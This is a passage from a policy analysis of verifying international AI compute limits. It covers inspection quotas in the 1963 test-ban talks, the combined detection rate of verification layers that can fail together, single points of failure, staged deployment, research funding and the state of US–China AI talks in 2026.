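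A halt assures the Verifier that no violation is continuing on the machines that are off, but it provides no information about hidden sites. The power to order a halt could be misused, like the power to withhold chip licences, so the agreement would need to define what evidence justifies a halt.

Each step needs a deadline. If the first three steps each took a week, the full site could do 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP before any halt, almost two-thirds of the cap. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations several times as often costs several times as much, and they doubt that saving a few hours matters when clarification and political decisions take days. At this site, the Verifier would save more time by shortening the discussions than by checking more often.

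Some cases will remain ambiguous even after the last step of escalation. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, so that a Prover can't build up a major violation from several doubtful ones. For example, if the Verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a finding is a violation, it could impose 30% of the full penalty. An honest Prover would sometimes be penalized for a broken disk, which is a reason to keep such penalties small.

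### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s show how states decide what chance of detection is enough. Seismographs could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. In a February 1963 memo, published by the State Department as *Memorandum for the File* (1963), CIA director John McCone recorded a briefing by William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency. Foster expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them.

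That would leave about 25 events. If one of them were a secret test and inspectors recognised any test they visited, three randomly chosen inspections would find it 12% of the time and seven would find it 28% of the time. A useful series of tests would be much harder to hide. An American fusion device of the time needed six or eight more tests to become even a limited weapon. If six of the 25 events were tests, three inspections would find at least one 58% of the time and seven would do so 90% of the time. Foster's staff likewise thought that the Soviet Union could probably conduct one or a few small tests undetected, but not a meaningful series.

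The right number depends on how much a single hidden test is worth and what would happen to a state caught carrying one out, so this arithmetic doesn't settle it. American officials who had seen much the same evidence gave different answers. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27* records the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, calling six to nine inspections satisfactory in 1962. According to McCone's memo, official policy was ten, and Foster thought six would do. The American demand fell over time, partly because seismology had improved. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that his government had reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. By April it was asking for seven, and Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, mentioned a fallback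 of five or six.

The Soviet figure of two or three had even less to do with detection. In his reply to Kennedy, Khrushchev wrote that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had offered a quota only to reach agreement. He regarded any more than three as spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, made matters worse. Soviet officials came away believing that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

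*The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the dispute to an older disagreement between Washington, which considered promises worthless without controls, and Moscow, which considered controls without disarmament a form of espionage. The chapter calls the adequacy of verification political and subjective. It also warns that a government that doesn't want an agreement can demand more certainty than the other side will allow, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from real concern.

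To get around the disagreement over the number of inspections, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of a quota covering several years, with more flexible rules for using it, in an April 1963 letter (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, State Department, 1963). In Dresher's game, the Soviet Union would then also know less often that no inspections remained. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July, and the treaty signed in August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

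The negotiators had therefore narrowed the rule until they could check it without visits. An AI agreement could make a similar trade by raising its cap. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the full site in the worked example would need about 11 months to break the limit instead of one. If the Verifier had a 22.5% chance of detecting the run each month, it would have a 94% chance of catching it before it finished, but the agreement would allow models trained with ten times as much computing.

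## Calculating combined detection when layers can fail together

A Prover that is considering a violation has to escape every check, so a Verifier with several layers needs one figure for their combined chance of detection. The usual method is to multiply the chances that each layer misses the violation. Suppose three layers would detect a false report at the worked-example site with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If they fail independently, then

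chance that all three miss = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06,

and together they detect the violation 94% of the time.

Layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. That isn't true of layers that depend on the same guards. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the Prover has corrupted the guards, which would disable all three layers without anyone noticing. The layers work as before only in the other 80% of cases, so the combined chance of detection falls from 94% to 0.8 × 0.94, or about 75%.

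Adding layers with the same weakness barely helps. A fourth layer that caught 90% of violations but relied on the same guards would raise the total to 79.5%, and no number of such layers could raise it above 80%. A layer that the guards couldn't affect would raise the total above 80% even if it caught only 20% of violations.

The difference can decide whether a state cheats. With a gain of 16 and a penalty of 4, the threshold for deterrence is 80%, so detection of 94% would deter the Prover but 75% would not, no matter how many layers the Verifier added under the same guards.

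These calculations use 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as each layer's detection rate when the guards are honest. If those rates already included the cases with corrupt guards, the combined rate would be 79%, so a Verifier has to know how its testers measured each layer's rate. The combined rate also applies to only one row of the coverage table.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers account for shared causes of failure with the *beta-factor model*. It attributes a share of each component's failures, β, to causes that affect the whole group, and the rest to causes that affect one component alone. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from an engineering software company, calls it the most basic model of shared-cause failures. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when a shared cause occurs.

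Suppose each layer misses 40% of violations and β is 25%. The shared cause then occurs 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each layer separately misses a third of violations, which accounts for the remaining 30 points. The chance that three layers all miss is

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.13,

about twice the 0.06 that independence would give. The table shows the combined chance of detection for other values of β.

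| β | Three layers | Six layers | Limit with unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 95.7% | 96% |
| 25% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80% |

Three independent layers detect more violations than six layers with a β of 25%. The version of the model that engineers use ignores the chance that several components fail separately at the same time. That is reasonable for pumps that rarely break but not for layers that miss 40% of violations, so the sum above includes that chance.

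Estimating β is the difficult part. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on a database that Idaho National Laboratory compiles from plants' failure reports, but AI verification has no such history. A β taken from accidental equipment failures would also probably be too low, because a Prover would look for shared weaknesses deliberately.

One nuclear practice does carry over. When one component has a deficiency, the NRC adjusts the probability of common-cause failure for all the redundant components the deficiency could have affected. In the example with a β of 25%, suppose one layer misses a violation that the Verifier staged as a test. The chance that the shared cause is present rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that the next layer will also miss rises from 40% to 50%.

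### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

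Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

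Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, this would be expected about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. In two cases, eight versions failed together. Versions from different universities also failed on the same cases, so separate locations and teachers didn't prevent the overlap.

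The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

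Their evidence covers one short program, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found the same pattern. Among the 48 versions that passed the entry test, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The versions came from different AI systems and used three programming languages, but many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

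A majority vote among three of these versions still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the same vote would have cut it to about 0.3.

If the Prover and the Verifier each write their own checking software, both will work from the same treaty text and will probably misread the same difficult passages. Layers that do different jobs, such as measuring power and interviewing staff, should share fewer honest mistakes than programs that do the same job.

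Staged violations can measure some of this dependence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Verification layers fail much more often, which makes them easier to test. If unusual workloads made the three layers in the opening example all fail together one time in five, they would all miss about 12 of 50 staged violations, instead of the 3 expected if they failed independently. Such tests can't reveal a shared weakness that the Prover is saving for a real violation.

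### Finding what the layers share

A Verifier can look for shared causes before it has any failure data. The NRC groups components that are similar in their purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because these are likely to fail together. For an AI agreement, the search could go as follows:

1. Choose one row of the coverage table and list the layers that cover it.
2. For each layer, write down its keys, vendors, analysis machines, software, custodians, staff and data sources. The trust assumptions already traced for each design supply many of these entries.
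3. Mark every entry that appears under more than one layer, again grouping those that one government can compel.
4. For each marked entry, decide whether its failure would be obvious. A power cut that stopped every tap would also stop the hashes, so the Verifier would notice at once. The dangerous causes are those that leave every instrument reporting normal results.
5. Estimate the chance of each silent failure and recalculate the total.

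Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" could work alone, so they are good substitutes for one another, but that doesn't mean they fail independently. The table lists what each layer relies on.

| Layer | Vendors and keys | Analysis | Custody | People and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chip maker and its signing key | The chips themselves, with separate trusted chips as a backup | Inspections and cameras to detect tampering | Chip tracking |
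| Network taps | Makers of taps and receivers | Trusted cluster | Guarded taps | The Prover's declarations, chip tracking |
| Power and other sensors | Makers of sensors | Trusted cluster | Sealed sensors | The Prover's declarations, chip tracking |
| Whistleblowers | None | The Verifier's staff | None | The Prover's staff |
| Interviews | None | The Verifier's staff | None | The Prover's staff |
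| National intelligence | None | Intelligence agencies | None | The Prover's staff, intercepted messages, computer intrusion |

All three technical layers need physical custody, and two of them send their evidence to a trusted cluster. The third would use similar trusted chips as a backup. All three also rely on tracking chips from the factory to find hidden sites.

The technical layers may come to share even more. Baker and colleagues point out that these mechanisms face many of the same security problems, which shared solutions might solve. For example, they suggest that all parties examine a simple, open-source design for taps and sensors together and then all use it. One thorough review is probably better than several hasty ones, but any flaw the reviewers missed would be in every device.

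The three personnel layers depend on people whom the Prover's government can vet, watch or threaten. Limiting a secret project to a few loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of spies all at once. Intelligence gathering is somewhat less likely to fail along with the other two layers because agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers.

Suppose each of the six layers catches half of all violations. If the layers were independent, together they would miss 1.6%. Now suppose that a shared cause disables the three technical layers 20% of the time, and that pressure on staff disables the three personnel layers 40% of the time. The technical group then detects 70% of violations and the personnel group about 53%. Together they miss 14%, about nine times as many as if all six layers were independent.

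### The reference architecture

The same procedure shows that Cankaya's reference architecture has highly redundant processors but less redundant evidence. The Verifier's accounting of how busy the machines were uses records from the network taps and the optional memory tests, and all of it is checked in the evaluation room. The cheapest way to run the memory tests would be to reuse the taps, which already have precise clocks, but then a flaw in the taps could affect both the network records and the memory tests.

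Evaluation clusters have the same weakness as N-version programs. They must produce identical verdicts, so their programmers have to follow one exact specification, and errors are likely to overlap where that specification is hard to apply. Requiring all clusters to agree limits the damage, because a mistake by one or two causes a dispute instead of a false pass. Knight and Leveson mention a similar rule on Swedish railways, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned the signals red.

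The whole system also depends on one guarded site, so diverse processors don't help if the guards fail. Cankaya and colleagues liken their gateway's problem to an insider threat, because the guards have to stop the Prover from communicating secretly with its own machines.

### Four recurring single points of failure

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone can defeat everything that depends on it. Four such components recur in the published designs.

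| Single point | What depends on it | What its failure could hide | Other evidence | Cost of the other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signing key | Workload certificates, weight snapshots, chip licences | Firmware that doesn't keep the agreed records | Network taps, power meters | Equipment at every site |
| Chip registry | Matching keys to machines, compute accounting, the search for hidden chips | Accelerators missing from the list | Production figures from packaging plants and memory makers | Suppliers disclose commercial data |
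| Evaluation room | Re-execution, analysis of tapped traffic, checks on training transcripts | False declarations that pass | A second room, or zero-knowledge proofs | Secrets in a second place, or slow proofs |
| Site custody | Taps, splitters, meters, seals, the evaluation room | Equipment that no longer measures what it should | Laboratory tests of randomly chosen parts, guards from several employers | More outsiders in a sensitive building |

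A failure in the evaluation room is the easiest to repair. The Verifier still has the hashes and the Prover still has the records, so the two sides can repeat the checks elsewhere. A stolen signing key is more serious, but taps and meters don't depend on it.

A lapse in custody can destroy evidence for good, since nobody can go back and measure last month's power use or traffic. An error in the registry may be the hardest failure to notice, because an accelerator missing from it sends no reports, draws no power at a declared site and never comes up in a random sample. Only an independent production count or a human source would reveal it.

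### What separation gains and costs

Reducing a shared dependence usually improves combined detection more than adding another layer does. The table applies four changes to the opening example, in which three layers share a 20% chance of silent failure.

| Change | Combined detection |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Add a fourth layer with a 90% detection rate but the same weakness | 80% |
| Halve the chance of the shared failure | 85% |
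| Remove the 70% layer from the shared group | 89% |
| Make all three layers independent | 94% |

Using different suppliers protects against a flaw in one product, though the chip industry is concentrated and may not always offer a choice. Having different owners protects against a single government or employer putting pressure on everyone involved. If one company guarded the taps and an international body guarded the meters, the Prover would have to corrupt both.

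Layers probably benefit most from relying on different physical principles. The N-version results suggest that separate authors doing the same task still make the same mistakes, and instruments that measure the same thing may also fail together. A battery that smoothed out a site's power draw would make the readings from two power meters misleading, even if the meters came from different makers, but a network tap would still record the traffic.

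Keeping the layers separate is expensive. The Shape of Code estimates that writing N versions of a program has traditionally cost about N times as much as writing one. AI coding tools have made the writing much cheaper, but people still have to vet each version. Each extra supplier also needs its own security review, and each extra owner can cause delays or disputes.

Using different equipment in each layer makes the Prover's secrets harder to protect. A violation has to get past every independent layer to go undetected, but a single leaking device is enough to expose the secrets. If six devices of different designs each had an independent 1% chance of an undiscovered leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 5.9%. If all six used one vetted design, they would probably be safe together or unsafe together, and the chance would stay near 1%. The Prover therefore has a legitimate reason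 to prefer common equipment.

### Whether an attacker has to beat every layer at once

Cankaya's argument that an attacker must defeat all the defences is strong when the layers are independent. Six independent layers that each caught half of violations would let a covert Prover escape only 1.6% of the time. If the layers can all fail through a shared cause, such as compromised guards, the Prover may have to defeat only the guards.

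The argument also assumes that the Prover has to act without knowing whether an attack will work. A Prover that can rehearse on a replica, or secretly find out which guards are corrupt, faces less uncertainty. Suppose that in the opening example it learns in advance whether the shared failure is available. In the 80% of cases where the failure is unavailable, it expects a 94% chance of detection and complies. In the other 20%, it cheats and escapes. The regime would deter most violations but detect none of those that occurred, so the 75% average would describe neither outcome. Rotating guards at random and removing parts for testing without notice would make the Prover's knowledge less reliable.

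However, attacking a shared component can create new evidence. Baker and colleagues argue that personnel layers protect the technical ones, because people who help to defeat a device may talk. A manufacturing expert told them that changing an existing chip's design would normally require several approvals, and many people in the company would know about it. If corrupting the guards took 20 accomplices, each with an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the plot would be exposed about a third of the time. Combined detection in the opening example would rise from 75% to 82%, which is above the limit for layers that all depend on the guards. The gain would be smaller if the state had chosen the accomplices for their loyalty or could threaten all of them.

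How much the argument reassures a Verifier also depends on how long the deception has to last. Corrupt guards would have to deceive their colleagues every day for the 33 days the full site needs to reach the cap. With a 2% chance of exposure each day, they would be exposed about half the time. A false entry in the chip registry has to succeed only once, possibly years before the forbidden run begins.

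## Introducing the layers in stages

Whistleblower programmes could start at short notice, while some of the other layers need chips that nobody has built. Waiting for every layer would leave both states unchecked for years, so published plans tend to begin with what already exists. For example, CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief, considers it feasible to begin by tracking computing and move gradually towards systems built into the hardware. The proposals fit roughly into four stages, which the table applies to the worked-example site.

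| Stage | Equipment | What the Verifier could certify about the site | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and people | Safe ways to report, rooms for interviews | The state has declared the site, and nobody has credibly contradicted the declaration | Both sides have exchanged lists of sites and chips and agreed to admit inspectors |
| Inspection | Chip register, seals, cameras, power cut-offs | All 100,000 accelerators are present, and those declared off are off | Samples match the register, and monitoring devices have withstood independent attacks |
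| Retrofit | Taps, sensors, evaluation room | Sampled records are true, and little computing is unexplained | A security chip has passed open review and sampled scans |
| Replacement | New accelerators with vetted security hardware | Each accelerator's own record is complete | None, but flaws will need repair |

No government has agreed to these conditions, but each later stage would rely on them as a minimum. For example, a tap is of little use in a building that nobody guards.

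### Declarations and people

The Prover would begin by listing its data centres, the accelerators in each and its large training runs. The Verifier would then look for people who know that something is missing from the list. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read part of what their employer has declared, so they can spot false entries. Regular in-person meetings with the Verifier would make it harder for a state to silence these employees. A national verification office could also hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. This would be a compromise between using a rival's own inspectors and relying on an international body, which takes longer to set up.

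Baker and colleagues don't estimate what any of this would cost. How well it works would depend heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person on a secret project had an independent 0.2% chance of exposing it, a project with 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, would have a 44% chance of exposure, and one with 30 people a 6% chance. Baker and colleagues also raise the idea of requiring AI systems that replace engineers to report violations. The operator could remove that behaviour, but the person who removed it might tell someone.

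At this stage, a Prover with a small and loyal team could still commit any violation, at the declared site or a hidden one.

### Inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips

Inspectors need no new technology to establish where accelerators are. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level adds chip attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring to short-notice visits. The researchers who proposed the scale considered that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Early inspections would therefore offer less assurance than someone familiar with nuclear safeguards might expect. Baker roughly estimates that they would cost no more than nuclear inspections.

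Inspectors can confirm that an accelerator is off, even though they can't see what a running one computes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, requires hardware that nobody can verify to stay off, under continuous checks. In the worked example, 3,100 accelerators at full peak speed would need just over a year to reach the cap, so if the other 96,900 stayed off, the site couldn't exceed the cap by itself within a year, whatever the 3,100 were computing. This would be simple to check, because the site's power draw should fall from about 100 MW to about 3 MW.

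The idle accelerators would cost the Prover about $1.7 billion a year at $2 per accelerator-hour. The limit of 3,100 would also have to cover all of the state's sites combined, since a Prover could move a half-trained model from one to another. Few governments would accept such a limit except in an emergency. In later stages, however, the Prover could switch off only the machines behind a failed tap or meter until someone repairs it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten see the main purpose of finer monitoring as avoiding complete shutdown, which lets lawful work continue and makes an agreement easier to accept.

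Officials could practise on a smaller scale first. Avellar and Grunewald point out that checks on exported AI chips would test many of the same methods, such as remote video inspections, and would be useful even if no treaty followed.

Two violations would still be possible. Accelerators that stay on could be used for any computation, and a hidden site would be no easier to find unless the register's total were checked against the number of chips factories had made.

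### Retrofitted devices

Taps, power sensors and sampled re-execution would let most of the site resume work under supervision. Time estimates for this stage vary the most, from Cankaya's target of weeks or months to the few years in *Verification for International AI Governance*. This may be partly because Cankaya's target is for fitting devices to existing data centres, while the other estimate includes developing the equipment and building a jointly verified data centre. Amodo sets no date and expects to improve robustness and precision step by step.

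At $30,000 each, the site's accelerators cost $3 billion, so Cankaya's cost target would allow $300 million at the 10% limit and $30 million at the preferred 1%. Baker and colleagues warn that a small margin of error might require a sensor or tap for every accelerator. The lower budget would then leave $300 for each device, including installation, or $2,400 if each eight-accelerator server needed only one. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest taps would require changes to hardware right next to the chips, which is often proprietary, so this stage may still need some new hardware.

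A working demonstration is much cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues expect one gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A successful demonstration would show that the parts work, but a state might still be able to defeat them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend building pilots and asking world-class attackers to break them before manufacturing in quantity. The attackers might come from intelligence agencies or an international contest run by NIST.

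Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks so that both sides can examine them, and keeping others confidential so that a Prover can't prepare for them all. The secrecy can partly compensate for haste, so it is more useful early on, before anyone has had time to fix weaknesses in the published checks. But the Prover needs to know what is in its building, so the secret part would have to be the choice of tests, not the devices.

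Even when every layer works, a run small enough to fit within the error of the compute balance would still be possible. If that error is 5%, such a run would take about 660 days to reach the cap.

### Replacement chips

At the same $30,000 each, new accelerators for the site would cost another $3 billion. The extra cost would be much lower if the operator was going to replace its machines anyway. Replacing the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would cost roughly $600 billion at that price, so most of them would probably stay in use until they wore out. Going by Ansari's figures, a feature that counts operations inside the chip would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread.

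During that wait, the retrofitted devices could become too coarse. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After about four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what takes 10^26 today, and the agreement would have to lower its cap to match. With a 5% error, a hidden run that once needed 660 days to reach the cap would then need seven. States would therefore need to start designing the replacement chips at the same time as the whistleblower programmes, even though they would install the chips last.

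Even with new chips, verification would miss old chips that nobody had found and any flaw that the designer had put into every new chip.

### Three views of where to begin

Most researchers agree that the technical layers aren't ready. They disagree about what is holding an agreement back.

Baker and colleagues would begin with people, because that layer is available, and add technical layers as research allows. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, would also begin with people on site but would impose far stricter rules from the start. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would first distinguish training from the use of existing models, and chip mechanisms would later permit more kinds of work with fewer visits. Better verification would therefore loosen restrictions under this plan, while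 Baker and colleagues would use it to make more ambitious rules possible.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They estimate that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. If so, two states alone couldn't expect to reach the replacement stage before a third country made their limit pointless.

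Cankaya and Amodo put engineering first. Cankaya thinks the equipment should be tested in advance, because leaders who suddenly came to see AI as an extreme danger would have little time. Participants at his workshop disagreed about whether having the equipment ready would change anyone's policy before then. Some thought it would, because people who consider the race reckless but continue it most often cite the fear that a rival won't stop. Others thought that governments currently judge the benefits of racing to be worth the risks, and that a good way to check compliance wouldn't change that judgment.

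A third group considers the lack of shared understanding more urgent. Shih and colleagues, in a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, emphasise mutual learning and research on verification that both countries can trust. They think finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, makes an even more modest recommendation, that the two countries work on safety in parallel and share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

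As a precedent for joint research before full agreement, Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. But those scientists were comparing instruments for a limit their governments had already signed in 1974. Joint research on AI would have no agreed rule to work towards, so it might drift towards interesting methods that no treaty needs. Its advantage is that a Chinese engineer who has tried to defeat a tap is more likely to trust it than one who receives it from an American laboratory.

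These priorities are compatible, since research, pilots and interviews need mostly different people. The conflict is over the draft treaty's strict early limits, which would impose burdens before the better checks existed.

### Pressure for more and more assurance

A Prover might hesitate to enter the first stage because it expects later stages to be more intrusive. A list of sites reveals little, but a register reveals how many chips the state could mobilise, and taps and an evaluation room bring the Verifier's equipment close to model weights and customer data. If each stage could still miss some violations, the Verifier can always cite them as a reason to ask for more access, and the Prover may suspect that the aim is to learn its secrets.

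As the cap falls, the Verifier has a legitimate reason to ask for more, but the Prover cannot easily tell whether a request is a pretext. The test-ban talks had the same problem. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal, and say that the United States would lose its technological lead under it.

The parties could reduce the risk to the Prover by agreeing at the start what each stage may reveal, and by linking any further demand to a published event, such as a lower cap or a failed test. They could also limit what leaves the evaluation room. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no to human auditors who receive intermediate results and design new tests as they go. AI auditors might eventually replace the human ones and have their memory wiped afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. None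 of this removes the Prover's basic worry that a state could leave the agreement and keep what it learned.

### What exists at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, no two states had completed even the first stage. The United States and China had announced talks but neither a limit on training nor an exchange of declarations.

The talks grew out of the May summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". In mid-November the channel was still not operational, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between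 senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They would have to settle what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, as an investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the Straits Times article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two presidents expect to meet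 again in Miami in December.

Two other agreements have some bearing on verification. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Because the accord is domestic, a foreign Verifier cannot rely on it. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Their records could one day help fill a chip register, but China is outside the group and objects to closed, exclusive groups.

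Research is further along than diplomacy and has proceeded in a different order. The most visible hardware work is for the retrofit stage, but Amodo and Lucid Computing are experimenting on racks rather than on a site of 100,000 accelerators. Work on the replacement stage consists of designs and small grants.

### Who would pay for the research

Funding has been tiny compared with the cost of the equipment to be monitored. The $4.1 million granted for FlexHEG research in 2024 would buy about 137 H100s. According to Baker and colleagues, the philanthropic organisation Longview announced a further $2–10 million in 2025 for mechanisms built into hardware, only some of it for verification. Even at the top of that range, the two sums total less than 0.5% of the cost of the accelerators at the worked-example site.

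Cankaya reports that the field is short of money and people, particularly chip, network and security engineers. He also found almost no one in mainland China working on verification for treaties, so few people could examine a Western device for the Chinese government. There is some interest in the subject there, though. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of what models do and for cryptographic proofs that keep weights and data secret.

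Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, fund the early work. Companies could host pilots voluntarily. Cankaya also expects some commercial demand, for instance from customers who want proof that a provider is running the model they paid for. Commercial customers would pay for checks on honest companies, so governments would probably still have to fund defences against a state.

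The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States and China prepare verification measures in their new diplomatic dialogue, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Its report cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the means to pace automated AI research through international coordination.
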